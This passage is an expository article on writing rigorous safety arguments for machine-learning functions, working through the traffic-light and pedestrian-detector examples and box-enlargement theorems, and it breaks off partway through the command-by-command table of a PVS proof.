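# Rigorous safety arguments for machine-learning functions and the role of theorem proving

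## What a safety argument is and when it is sound

A safety argument is the reasoning that leads from evidence and assumptions to the claim that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case, or assurance case, is the document that presents this argument and its evidence. Regulations for nuclear power, medical devices and air-traffic control require safety cases. Since at least 2017, researchers have been trying to write them for machine-learning functions, which are components that learn their behaviour from data and do a defined job in a larger system. One example is a neural network that draws boxes around pedestrians in camera images.

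Part of a safety argument can be written in formal logic. A theorem prover, which is software that finds proofs or helps a person build them, can then check every step. A successful check shows that the reasoning is correct, but not that the premises are true.

### What the argument adds to the evidence

For a long time, engineers worked without explicit safety arguments. They investigated accidents, wrote down the practices that would have prevented them, and checked that the next project followed those practices. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, describes how the more advanced industries moved from prescribed practices to lists of objectives. The guidelines for airliner software, DO-178C, contain 71 objectives for the most critical programs but no explicit account of why meeting them all makes the software safe enough. Rushby does not dispute the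 results. When he wrote, no serious aircraft incident had been traced to faulty software, though some had been traced to faulty requirements. But a good record with one kind of system is weak evidence about another kind, and machine-learning functions have no comparable record. Someone who wants to put one in a car therefore has to explain why it is safe enough, as well as provide test results.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence plus a "clear, comprehensive and defensible argument" for a claim about a system's safety in a particular operating context. The context is part of the claim because the same road-sign detector may be safe in a car that only warns its driver but unsafe in a car that brakes by itself.

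### A small safety case

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a graphical notation from the University of York, is in wide use for drawing such arguments. A *goal* is a claim. A *strategy* explains how lower goals together support a higher one. *Context* fixes what the words in a goal refer to, and a *solution* is a piece of evidence. The author splits goals into smaller goals until evidence can support each of them directly. GSN also has elements for assumptions and justifications. Here is an invented case for the traffic lights at one junction:

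| GSN element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal G1 | Two streams of traffic whose paths cross never have green at the same time. |
| Context | The junction plan, with its list of conflicting streams. |
| Assumption A1 | Every pair of streams whose paths cross is on the list. |
| Strategy | Argue separately about the control program and the lamp circuits. |
| Goal G2 | The program never commands green for two streams on the list at once. |
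| Solution for G2 | A machine-checked proof about the program. |
| Goal G3 | If a lamp shows green without a command, a monitor switches every green off. |
| Solution for G3 | A laboratory record: 500 deliberately introduced lamp faults, all caught. |

In a GSN diagram these entries are boxes, and arrows run from each goal down to whatever supports it. The diagram is easy to follow, but parts of its meaning are left open. If the city repaints the junction, for example, it is unclear whether G1 becomes false, becomes meaningless, or is still true of the junction as it was before. Rushby complained in 2015 that GSN's context elements had no well-defined meaning and that their interpretation was still under debate. He considers a precise reading of the case more important than good graphics and convenient tools.

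### Valid, sound and merely persuasive

An argument is *valid* if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true. It is *sound* if it is valid and its premises are true. The traffic-light case is invalid, although it is persuasive and many reviewers would probably pass it. Suppose a lamp sticks on green. The monitor detects this and switches the greens off, but that takes time, and until it happens two crossing streams can both have green. The premises G2, G3 and A1 are then all true, but the conclusion G1 is false.

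We can repair the argument by specifying in G3 that the monitor switches every green off within 0.3 seconds, and weakening G1 to the claim that two crossing streams never have green together for longer than 0.3 seconds. The conclusion then follows. Suppose two crossing streams had green together for longer than that. By A1 the pair is on the list, so by G2 the program was not commanding both greens when the overlap began, and at least one lamp was showing green without a command. By G3 every green was off at some moment in the next 0.3 seconds, which contradicts the assumption. Traffic engineers would have to judge whether 0.3 seconds of double green is tolerable, a question that readers of the first version had no reason to ask.

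The repaired argument is valid but may still be unsound. If the city paints a cycle lane across the junction and nobody updates the list, A1 is false. Every step of the proof is still valid, but a cyclist and a lorry can both have a green light at the same time.

In a *deductive* step, true premises guarantee the conclusion, as in the proof just given. An *inductive* step only makes its conclusion more credible. An example is inferring that the monitor will catch the faults that occur in the street because it caught all 500 faults in the laboratory. A *defeater* is a recorded reason for doubting a claim, piece of evidence or reasoning step. A defeater for the inference about the monitor would be that the laboratory was at 20 degrees, while the roadside cabinet reaches 60 in July.

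Realistic safety cases contain inductive steps, typically at the bottom, where evidence supports the claims. Rushby finds no satisfactory or generally agreed method for assessing these steps, and he takes deductive proof as the benchmark. He regrets the influence of the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, whose 1950s model of argument appealed to some pioneers of safety cases. Toulmin had in mind disputes in ethics and aesthetics, where the parties may not agree on premises, and he gave up logic's separation of reasoning from subject matter. In logic, anyone who accepts "A implies B" and "A" has to accept B, whatever the letters stand for. This separation helps reviewers because, once the logic is settled, the traffic engineers need to discuss only A1, G2 and G3, and nobody has to reread the whole case to check for a missing step.

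UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, uses "valid" in a different sense from logicians. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) reports that, under the standard, an argument is valid when evidence supports every claim and that evidence consists of factual, objective data. An argument can meet this definition without being logically valid, as the first version of the traffic-light case arguably does.

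### What a theorem prover checks

Someone first has to translate the English into formulas. G2 becomes the statement that, for every pair of streams *a*, *b* on the list and every time *t*, the program does not command green for both *a* and *b* at *t*. The prover then searches for a derivation of the conclusion from the premises. The repaired traffic-light case has a short derivation, but the original has none, because nothing in its premises excludes the moments before the monitor acts.

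An *automated* prover, such as Vampire, searches for the derivation without human help. This takes little human work when it succeeds, but when it fails, the user may not know whether the argument is invalid or the search ran out of time. With an *interactive* prover, such as Isabelle or Lean, a person guides the proof while the software checks each step and fills in routine parts. This takes more work but can prove arguments that automated search cannot. Many provers also rely on a proof checker, a small program that accepts a finished proof only if each step follows the rules, so a bug in the much larger search software cannot let a false proof through.

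None of this shows that the premises are true, because a prover cannot check them against the actual junction. It will accept A1 with the cycle lane missing, and it will accept a formula that does not mean what its author thinks it means. It will also accept premises that contradict each other, and in classical logic any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, including that the junction is safe.

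### Why machine-learning functions strain the approach

G2 is achievable for the traffic-light program because the required behaviour fits on a page and an engineer can compare the code with it, but neither condition holds for a machine-learning function.

Nobody writes down the required output for each input of a machine-learning function. Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, considers a complete specification infeasible for all but the most trivial applications. Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, call this a paradox because machine learning is particularly useful where an exact specification, such as one of what defines a human, is impossible, which leaves nothing exact to test the result against. The training data serve as the specification instead. A network can therefore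 agree perfectly with its data and still not do what the engineers wanted, because the data left something out.

A reviewer also cannot tell which pedestrians the network will miss by reading every line of its code. A single high-definition video frame contains over six million numbers, and the code computes an output from them using learned weights. Burton and Herd (2023), in *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, call "pedestrian" an emergent phenomenon relative to an image's pixel values, in that no pixel value on its own represents a pedestrian.

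Failures also occur without any fault in the software. The older car-safety standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions such as a broken chip or a programming error. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers systems that have no such faults but still behave dangerously, for example because they cannot perceive their surroundings correctly. ISO identifies machine learning as a case where this matters, and calls the circumstance that exposes the weakness a *triggering condition*. In Burton's account, a limitation in the training data or the architecture leaves a weakness in the model, and some input, such as low sun on a wet road, exposes it. The model then gives a wrong output, later processing fails to compensate, and the system does something unsafe.

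### Where the uncertainty enters

Burton and Herd write the safety requirement on a machine-learning function as a contract:

∀ i ∈ I . A(i) ⇒ G(i, M(i))

Here I is the set of possible inputs and M the model. A stands for the assumptions about the rest of the system and about the operational domain, the conditions in which the system is meant to work. G is the guarantee that the output has to meet. The formula requires the guarantee for every input that satisfies the assumptions. No realistic perception model will manage that, so they weaken it:

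P( G(i, M(i)) | A(i) ) ≥ AC

The probability is taken over inputs as they arrive in operation, and AC, the acceptance criterion, is the lowest tolerable value. The trouble is that nobody knows the distribution of inputs in operation for something as complex as driving. What a developer can do is count failures in a sample:

λ = (samples that satisfy A and violate G) / (samples that satisfy A)

The argument then needs λ to be close to the failure probability, which is the chance that the function fails on one input drawn at random from operation. Burton and Herd use the term "assurance gap" for the lack of knowledge about the difference between the two.

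In a hypothetical test set of 10,000 images, 500 were taken at night. A detector fails on five of the night images and one of the daytime images, so the measured failure probability λ is 6 in 10,000. In operation, 40 per cent of the inputs come at night. If the failure rates by day and by night stay the same, the overall failure probability is about 41 in 10,000, nearly seven times the measured figure, even though the network is unchanged and the arithmetic is correct.

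The gap can also widen because testers often cannot measure the guarantee G directly. They instead measure a property that they expect to go with G, such as robustness to small changes in the image, so the safety argument must also include reasons to believe that the two go together.

Burton and Herd trace this uncertainty to the input space and the task, the data, and the model. Streets change, and no list of what can appear in them is complete. Data can be inaccurate or incomplete. A large model can react unpredictably to an input unlike those it was trained on. Burton and Herd also adopt a distinction between doubts about context, evidence and inference from an earlier scheme by Richard Hawkins and others. In the traffic-light case, these would be doubts about whether the list is complete, whether the laboratory record is trustworthy, and whether G1 follows from the premises. A theorem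 prover can remove the last doubt but does not affect the other two.

Statistics cannot remove all of the remaining uncertainty. Burton and Herd adopt a four-level scale of uncertainty from the economist Sheila Dow. At the first two levels, probabilities make sense and a confidence interval can express the uncertainty. Level three concerns whether the evidence is complete, and level four concerns whether anyone understands the structure that produces the outcomes. They argue that the assurance gap is particularly sensitive to levels three and four. The night images support this, because a hundred times as many test images in the same proportions would have given a very narrow confidence interval around the wrong number.

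Burton and Herd's paper is conceptual and does not measure the gap for any real function. It states the assumption as a formula, with an approximation sign between the measured rate and the real one. In a logical argument, that sign has to become a premise, the *generalisation premise* that what holds on the collected data also holds in the operational domain. A prover can use this premise in a derivation but cannot establish it.

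### What the standards leave to the author

ISO 21448 offers what ISO calls a "general argument framework". The developer has to set acceptance criteria for the remaining risk, evaluate known dangerous scenarios, estimate the risk from unknown ones, and judge the result. A criterion can be a number, such as an acceptable accident rate. The developer is responsible for choosing and defending that number, and for arguing from test results that it has been met.

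ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), or ISO/PAS 8800, is closer to the subject. It has a clause on assurance arguments and an annex with an example structure. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), the development process in ISO/PAS 8800 begins with constructing the argument and defining the safety requirements. ISO did not set detailed requirements for the process or the product because, as the introduction explains, applications vary too widely and the technology changes too fast. The document instead gives principles for the argument, which each project must write itself.

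Two papers identify specific gaps in the ISO documents. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already broken down the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. The paper says this has not been done for level 3 systems, which drive themselves under some conditions and hand control back to the driver. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026) finds the existing solutions in both ISO documents incomplete for language models in vehicles.

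AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, gives developers more concrete guidance. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), published at York, divides the method into six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Each stage comes with a GSN pattern, an argument template with blanks in curly brackets that developers fill in for their system. Developers can also return to earlier stages. For example, if verification shows that a road-sign detector breaks its requirements under certain conditions, they may have to revise the robustness requirements and collect more data.

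Paterson and colleagues warn that a ready-made argument can be dangerous in a setting it does not fit. They also limit the method mainly to supervised learning that is complete before deployment, and large language models are not their main concern. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) adds that AMLAS deals primarily with development time, which seems fair even though the sixth stage covers deployment. The patterns are also hard to use with a theorem prover because they are written in English, and whoever writes the argument must do all the work of translating them into logic.

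Two of the three documents are under revision. ISO 21448:2022 is still the published edition, but a second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, according to ISO's schedule. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision on 10 February 2026 and dropped a plan to reissue it as two specifications of the same type. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects for full International Standards under the title *Road Vehicles — AI Safety*. Part 1 covers definitions and concepts, and Part 2 covers general requirements. Later parts are to set more detailed requirements for methods such as machine learning. AMLAS has no such official standing. A York group issued it in 2021 "as guidance only", and the peer-reviewed account followed in 2025. A team that writes a safety case for a car today will probably have to defend it during the car's life against definitions ISO has not yet written.

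## Stating the safety claim: the pedestrian detector example

In Burton and Herd's contract, G is the guarantee that each output must meet. Anyone applying the contract to a pedestrian detector must first write G down. The detector takes a camera image and returns rectangles, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1. Its developers will already have a standard measure of how well the rectangles fit, but *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (Cheng, Schuster and Burton, 2021) explains why that measure is unsuitable for the safety claim and proposes a different claim.

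### Two boxes and their scores

The standard number is intersection over union, or IoU. For a predicted box P and a label L, which is the box an annotator drew around the pedestrian,

IoU(P, L) = area(P ∩ L) / area(P ∪ L)

The IoU is 0 if the boxes do not overlap and 1 if they coincide. Benchmarks usually use a threshold to turn this value into a yes or no. For example, *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) counts a pedestrian as detected if a predicted box has an IoU above 0.5, and otherwise as missed.

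Suppose a label is 60 pixels wide and 180 tall, an area of 10,800 pixels. One detector predicts a box 48 pixels wide and 180 tall, flush with the label's left edge. The overlap is 8,640 pixels and the union is 10,800, so the IoU is 0.8, which passes comfortably. But the box misses a strip 12 pixels wide on the right. If the pedestrian is 60 centimetres across, that strip contains 12 centimetres of their arm and leg.

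A second detector predicts a box 120 pixels wide and 240 tall, with the whole label inside it. The overlap is 10,800 pixels and the union 28,800, so the IoU is 0.375. Although the box contains the whole pedestrian, a benchmark with a threshold of 0.5 scores this as a missed pedestrian and also as a false alarm, because the box matches no label.

A car that treats everything outside the boxes as free road could hit the first pedestrian but not the second, so the dangerous prediction has a higher IoU than the harmless one. A developer could in principle aim for an IoU of exactly 1, which would guarantee that the box covers the label, but Cheng and colleagues point out that detectors were far from achieving this. The best detector they could cite in 2021 scored 78.5 per cent on COCO, a general image benchmark. That score is mean average precision (mAP), a summary measure that itself depends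 on an IoU threshold.

A single average over a test set also reveals little or nothing about a model's weak points, according to *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic*, an undated article from Fraunhofer, the institute where Cheng and colleagues worked. The choice of test set can hide weak points too. Feifel and colleagues show that the most common benchmark subset, which selects pedestrians by height in pixels and visible share, can leave out a person standing directly in front of the car. Medical imaging also suffers from ill-chosen measures, which *Common Limitations of Image Processing Metrics* (Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues, 2021) describes as a core problem in that field.

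*Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared published detectors and found that the more accurate ones were not necessarily safer. But it measured safety with its own coverage criterion, so the result partly follows from the definition. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides a more independent test, reporting how closely several scores tracked the collision rate of a simulated car. The correlation was 0.699 for mAP and 0.925 for a score that combines standard accuracy with coverage and distance. The coverage-and-distance part alone reached only 0.814, barely more than the 0.806 of an ordinary accuracy score from the nuScenes benchmark. Coverage seems to add information to accuracy measures, but these figures give no reason to drop those measures.

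### Containment, and the planner behind it

Cheng and colleagues define a detection as safe if the predicted box strictly contains the pedestrian's labelled box. The first box above fails and the second passes. The 2022 paper by Liao and colleagues instead grades detections by intersection over ground truth, the share of the labelled area that lies inside the predicted box. It is 0.8 for the first box and 1 for the second.

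The definition is about the label. Whether the label surrounds the actual person is a separate premise, and one that is easy to forget.

It also rests on an assumption about the motion planner, the software that chooses the car's path. Cheng and colleagues assume that the planner never enters a predicted box but keeps no extra distance from it. The car then can't hit a pedestrian who is entirely inside a box, but it could hit an arm that sticks out. Containment would not prevent a collision if the planner sometimes cut through boxes, and it would be stricter than necessary if the planner always stayed a metre away from them.

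Even with the right planner, the claim has a gap, because a box in the image does not determine how far away the pedestrian is. A 1.8-metre-tall person 10 metres away looks the same size as a 3.6-metre-tall object 20 metres away. If the system estimates 20 metres, the car starts braking too late even though the predicted box covers the pedestrian perfectly. Liao and colleagues raised this kind of counterexample in 2022, and for three-dimensional detectors they require that the predicted object also be no farther away than the real one. The two-dimensional claim needs a similar premise about whichever component estimates distance.

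Containment also sets no limit on box size, so a detector that draws one box around the entire image always satisfies it. Liao and colleagues note that, in three dimensions, a detector could place every prediction just in front of the car and keep the car from moving. They therefore use accuracy measures alongside the safety requirement. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) combines the two for aircraft in a score that requires both full coverage of the runway and a sufficient IoU.

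Finally, the claim has to specify which pedestrians it covers. Cheng and colleagues start from a hazard involving a fully visible pedestrian within "a certain distance", which they don't specify. Fraunhofer's article suggests limits a developer might set: people between 50 and 250 centimetres tall, 3 to 50 metres away, and less than half hidden. Feifel and colleagues derive a distance from braking. Assuming a friction coefficient of 0.3 and a processing time of 0.4 seconds, and adding some length, they calculate that an automatic emergency stop from 30 km/h takes 22 metres. At that distance, a 1.7-metre pedestrian is about 190 pixels tall in their images. The same formula gives about 45 metres at 50 km/h. Setting the limit this way seems better, because anyone who disputes the number can dispute the friction or the speed.

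### The post-processor

Many predicted boxes find the pedestrian but leave an edge uncovered. Cheng and colleagues do not retrain the network to fix this. They add a small program, a post-processor, between the detector and the planner. It works in three steps, the first two before the car goes on the road:

1. For every training image, and every predicted box that does not fully cover its label, measure the smallest enlargement that would make it do so, separately for width and height.
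2. Keep the largest width factor and the largest height factor found.
3. In operation, enlarge every predicted box by these two factors.

In the paper's example, one box must grow to 1.9 times its width to cover its label. Another must grow to 1.8 times its width and 1.2 times its height. A third already covers its label. The program stores 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height, which come from different boxes, and from then on enlarges every box to 2.28 times its area.

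The first step measures distances from the centre of the box because the box grows around that fixed point. The centre of the 48-pixel box from before is 24 pixels from the box's left and right edges and 36 pixels from the label's right edge, so the factor is 36/24 = 1.5, although the label is only 1.25 times as wide as the box. The box grows equally to the left, where the extra width isn't needed to cover the label.

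The stored factors hold for the training images by construction. Whether they hold on the street depends on the generalisation premise, which here requires that no pedestrian in the operational domain ever needs a larger factor than the worst case in the training set. A single pedestrian who needs a width factor of 2.0 makes the claim false. The measured factors are probably also too low for new images, since a network tends to draw better boxes on images it was trained on. Cheng and colleagues call for a factor that allows for variation in the training data, and using the maximum is their simplest version. They acknowledge that their premise is extremely strong, and adopt it to keep their formal proof of the argument easy to follow. Statistical methods can replace it with a weaker guarantee that covers a stated share of cases.

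### A factor from geometry

The following year the same three researchers and a colleague looked for a factor that nobody has to measure. Schuster, Seferis and colleagues (2022), in *Unaligned but Safe*, suppose that the IoU between a predicted box and its label is at least some number α, and ask how much the box must grow to be certain of covering the label. Their theorem gives the answer: multiplying width and height by

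k = (2 − α) / α

always suffices, and no smaller factor does.

The proof starts with the overlap of the two boxes, I, which is itself a rectangle. The union is at least as large as the label, so

area(I) / area(L) ≥ area(I) / area(P ∪ L) ≥ α

The ratio of the label's width to the overlap's width, multiplied by the same ratio for their heights, equals area(L) / area(I), which is at most 1/α. Both ratios are at least 1 because the overlap lies inside the label, so neither can exceed 1/α. The overlap therefore spans at least a fraction α of the label's width and at least a fraction α of its height.

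Now let the overlap grow around its own centre until it covers the label. If the overlap is x wide, the label is at most x/α wide, and the uncovered part at most x/α − x. In the worst case all of that lies on one side. Half the width then has to grow from x/2 to x/2 + (x/α − x), and dividing the second by the first gives

k = 1 + 2(1/α − 1) = (2 − α) / α

The same holds for the height. The post-processor enlarges the predicted box rather than the overlap, but the predicted box contains the overlap. When two rectangles grow by the same factor, the sides of the larger move outward at least as far as those of the smaller, so the larger still contains the smaller. The enlarged prediction therefore contains the enlarged overlap, which contains the label.

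No smaller factor works for every box. Suppose a predicted box has the label's height and α times its width, and is flush with one side of the label. Its IoU is exactly α, and it must be enlarged by the full factor k to cover the label. The 48-pixel box was such a case, with α = 0.8 and k = 1.5. For α = 0.5, a box 30 pixels wide at the left edge of the 60-pixel label has its centre 15 pixels from its own sides and 45 from the label's right edge, so its width has to triple, which gives k = 3.

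Solving the formula for the IoU gives α = 2/(1 + k), the minimum IoU at which a chosen factor k is safe. In the earlier example, the width factor of 1.9 requires an IoU of at least 0.69, and the height factor of 1.2 requires at least 0.91. The pair is therefore safe by geometry alone only when the IoU is at least 0.91. Below that, its safety depends on the training data.

### Measured factors in a simulator

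Schuster and colleagues compared the theorem with measurements. They took YOLOv5s, a small, fast detector, and trained it on images from the driving simulator CARLA. The dataset has 820 training images, of which they used 738 for training and 82 for validation, and 208 test images. They then measured the width factors that boxes of the class "car" needed on the training data:

| IoU at least | Factor from the theorem | Largest measured | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean + 6 standard deviations |
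|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.667 | 2.360 | 1.078 | 0.130 | 1.857 |
| 0.5 | 3.000 | 2.261 | 1.075 | 0.118 | 1.780 |
| 0.7 | 1.857 | 1.588 | 1.057 | 0.078 | 1.524 |
| 0.9 | 1.222 | 1.128 | 1.023 | 0.030 | 1.202 |

At α = 0.5, a typical box needed to grow by less than a tenth, but the worst one had to grow by a factor of 2.261. No box needed the theorem's full factor of 3.

The maximum is so far above the mean that a rule of thumb could set the factor too low. Six standard deviations above the mean gives a factor of 1.780, which would have left the worst car, at about ten standard deviations, partly uncovered. Chebyshev's inequality, which Schuster and colleagues mention, holds for any distribution but gives weak assurance for a safety claim. It limits the share of boxes beyond six standard deviations to 2.78 per cent, or one in 36, provided that the measured mean and deviation are the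 true ones.

The experiment illustrates the theorem and shows how skewed such factors can be, but its numbers are not suitable for a safety case. It provides little evidence about pedestrians because the dataset contains none, the table covers only widths, and the images are synthetic. The factors also come from images the network had trained on, and the paper does not report whether 2.261 would have been enough for the 208 test images.

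### Counting the planner's buffer

Real planners do keep some distance from obstacles, and Schuster and colleagues subtract it. If the planner always leaves a buffer X on each side of a box of physical width W, the box and buffer together are kW + 2X wide. For this to reach three times W, k has to be at least 3 − 2X/W. The buffer helps least with wide objects, so the calculation uses the widest one possible. By the paper's figures for German traffic law, a car can be up to 2.5 metres wide and 7 metres long. Seen across its diagonal it measures 7.43 metres. With a buffer of 50 centimetres,

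k = 3 − (2 × 0.5) / 7.43 ≈ 2.87

That is a small reduction, and the formula is more conservative than necessary. It assumes the predicted box is 7.43 metres wide, but a box that needs tripling is only half as wide as the car, and 50 centimetres is a larger fraction of a smaller box's width. Calculating that case directly gives about 2.73.

For pedestrians the buffer matters far more. An IoU of at least 0.5 means that the box covers at least half of the label's width. If the label is at most a metre across, no more than 50 centimetres of it can stick out at the side of the box, and a buffer of 50 centimetres covers that without any widening. The developer has to be sure that the planner always keeps the buffer and converts it correctly from metres to pixels. The developer also has to be sure that the same 50 centimetres are not already reserved for steering error or for a pedestrian who steps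 sideways.

### The premise that remains

Schuster and colleagues contrast their factor with the measured one, whose guarantee depends on generalisation from the data. The contrast is fair for the factor itself. With their version of the measurement, which includes only boxes with an IoU of at least α, the argument assumes that in operation the IoU stays above α and no box needs more than the stored factor. The theorem makes the second assumption unnecessary, but the first is still a claim about unseen images, and only data can support it.

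Benchmark miss rates give an idea of how often it fails, because a "miss" at the usual threshold is precisely a pedestrian for whom no box reaches an IoU of 0.5. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*, ran several detectors on 194,909 pedestrians in images from 31 European cities. With boxes below a confidence of 0.5 discarded, Cascade R-CNN missed 8.14 per cent. Three other pedestrian detectors, CSP, ALFNet and MGAN, missed 36 to 44 per cent. Many of these people were partly hidden or far away, so the rates for a claim about nearby, fully visible pedestrians should be lower. They would have to be a great deal lower to meet the detection rate of over 99 per cent that Fraunhofer's article gives as an example of usual safety expectations. (The miss rate of 87.3 per cent in *Do Not Forget the Obvious* (2026) is no guide here, since the test deliberately selected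 frames likely to contain missed pedestrians.)

Some of these misses are boxes that overlap the pedestrian too little. A smaller α would bring them under the theorem, but the required enlargement factor rises rapidly, from 3 to 19 at α = 0.1. In the other misses, there is no box to enlarge. Schuster and colleagues state that they address only misaligned boxes and leave disappearing objects to later work. A developer can recover some lost pedestrians by accepting boxes of any confidence, which cut Cascade R-CNN's miss rate to 1.20 per cent. But this also lets in more boxes with nobody inside, and the post-processor enlarges those too.

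### The price of tripling

Tripling a box's width and height multiplies its area by nine, which hardly any box needs. The proof above shows that a box that has to triple in width needs no extra height, but the post-processor has to enlarge both because it cannot determine which dimension is too small.

For a pedestrian 60 centimetres wide with a perfect box, tripling adds 60 centimetres on each side. If the pedestrian is waiting half a metre from the kerb, the box blocks 10 centimetres of road, which is tolerable. But an IoU of 0.5 also permits a box twice as wide as the person, which tripling widens to 3.6 metres. Parked cars are a bigger problem. The box for a car 1.8 metres wide at the edge of a lane gains 1.8 metres on the traffic side. In a lane of 3.25 metres, this leaves less than 1.5 metres to drive through, so a planner that never enters a box would have to stop.

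Needless braking is also disruptive. In an example from *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026), a false obstacle required only moderate braking at any one moment (1.46 m/s²), but it persisted for 24 frames and the disruption added up. False obstacles far enough to the side required no steering, but enlargement takes away that sideways clearance.

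Correcting each side of the box separately can keep the box smaller. *TriCCOT* (2026), a system for detecting objects in space, does this with corrections learned from data, which can also shift a box that is systematically off to one side. However, *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) compared one, two and four separate margins and found a single uniform margin more efficient in its case. Neither method covers the worst case, and the theorem cannot use separate corrections because it has to allow for an error on either side.

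The other way is to require a higher IoU. At α = 0.8 the factor falls to 1.5 and the area to 2.25 times the original, which a planner could probably tolerate on most streets. But the premise then has to hold at 0.8, so the guarantee no longer covers pedestrians whose boxes have an IoU between 0.5 and 0.8.

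## Proving the argument in a theorem prover

Cheng and colleagues also wrote a safety argument for their post-processor, the program that enlarges every predicted box. They drew it as a GSN diagram, translated the diagram into logic, and tried to prove the argument in PVS, an interactive theorem prover from the American research institute SRI. They could complete the proof only after adding two premises missing from the diagram. The finished proof is short enough to follow command by command, but one of its premises is far stronger than its English wording suggests.

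### From the diagram to formulas

The diagram has one goal, G1, and two supporting premises:

- G1: In the operational domain, the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians.
- E1: The training data are a faithful approximation of the operational domain.
- E2: On the training data, the enlarged boxes cover the labels.

E1 is this argument's version of the generalisation premise.

In the formulas, d stands for an image. Training(d) means that d belongs to the training set, and ODD(d) that it belongs to the operational domain. DNN(d) is the network's prediction, label(d) the annotator's box, and ground_truth(d) the box around the pedestrian's real position. Enlarge applies the factors 1.9 for width and 1.2 for height. E2 and G1 then become

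E2: ∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), label(d))

G1: ∀d: ODD(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d))

where ∀d means "for every image d" and the arrow means "if … then".

E1 is harder to translate because "faithful approximation" has no fixed meaning. Cheng and colleagues mention one candidate, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, a theory that bounds how often a learned function errs on new data. They choose a much stronger condition:

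E1: ∀Behavior, F₁, F₂: (∀d: Training(d) → Behavior(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d))) → (∀d: ODD(d) → Behavior(F₁(DNN(d)), F₂(d)))

Here F₁ is any function that changes the network's output, such as enlargement. F₂ is any function that assigns a box to an image, such as the label. Behavior is any relation between two boxes, such as covering. According to E1, a relation that holds on every training image also holds on every image in the operational domain. PVS can express E1 because its language builds on higher-order logic, as SRI's *PVS Documentation* explains. In higher-order logic, "for every" can range over functions and relations as well as objects.

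The PVS file is less detailed than these formulas. It declares a type BB for bounding boxes but gives it no corners, width or area. It omits the factors 1.9 and 1.2 and treats enlargement as an arbitrary function from BB to BB. It also assigns exactly one BB to each image, although a street scene can show several pedestrians or none. This does not invalidate the proof, because a BB can be interpreted as a set of boxes.

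### Where the proof gets stuck

E1 and E2 do not imply G1. Suppose the annotators labeled only heads and torsos, so that a pedestrian 180 pixels tall has a label covering the upper 90. Suppose also that the network reproduces the labels exactly and the car encounters only images from the training set. Enlarging the network's box by a factor of 1.2 adds 9 pixels at the top and 9 at the bottom, which leaves the lowest 81 pixels of the pedestrian uncovered. E1 is true because every image comes from the training set, and E2 is true because the enlarged boxes cover the labels. But G1 is false because the box misses part of the pedestrian, and the car may hit that part.

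The English wording hides this gap. In the paper, E2 is about covering "the ground-truth label of the pedestrian", a phrase that could mean the annotator's box or the pedestrian's real position. The formulas use separate functions for the two. Anyone who attempts the proof can show that the enlarged box covers label(d), but the goal asks for ground_truth(d). Cheng and colleagues therefore add

E3: ∀d: Training(d) → Cover(label(d), ground_truth(d))

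The proof still does not go through. A human reader sees at once that if the enlarged box covers the label and the label covers the pedestrian, the enlarged box covers the pedestrian. But the PVS file gives no definition of Cover. As far as the premises go, it could mean "is exactly one pixel wider than". If A is one pixel wider than B, and B is one pixel wider than C, then A is two pixels wider than C, so the relation does not carry over from A to C. The missing premise is that covering is transitive:

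E4: ∀A, B, C: (Cover(A, B) ∧ Cover(B, C)) → Cover(A, C)

Finding E3 is more valuable than finding E4, because E3 is a claim about the annotators' work that may well be false, while no engineer would dispute E4. If a safety case omits E3, nobody has a reason to audit the labels. Cheng and colleagues also use E3 to warn about methods that calculate confidence in a goal from its listed evidence.

A person had to identify both premises, because a failed proof in PVS shows only the formula left unproved. The translation deserves much of the credit, since a careful reader could spot the mismatch between E2 and G1 by comparing their formulas, without any software. The prover helps because nobody can finish the proof without making that comparison.

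### The proof, command by command

PVS shows two lists, the formulas that the user may assume and the formulas still to prove. The user types commands that change these lists until nothing remains. Cheng and colleagues begin with a lemma, which is an intermediate result:

E5: ∀d: Training(d) → Cover(Enlarge(DNN(d)), ground_truth(d))

E5 makes the same claim as G1, but about the training images. Its proof takes eight commands:

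| Command | Effect |
|---|---|
| `lemma E2`, `lemma E3`, `lemma E4` | Adds the three premises to the assumptions. |
| `skolem 1 ("d1")` | Replaces "every image d" in the goal with one arbitrary image, d1. Anything proved about d1 then holds for every image. |
| `inst -2 "d1"` | Applies E3 to d1: if d1 is a training image, its label covers the pedestrian. |
| `inst -3 "d1"` | Applies E2 to d1: if d1 is a training image, the enlarged box covers the label. |
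| `inst -1`, with three boxes | Applies E4 to the enlarged box, the label and the pedestrian's real box in d1. |
| `grind` | Completes the remaining steps automatically. |

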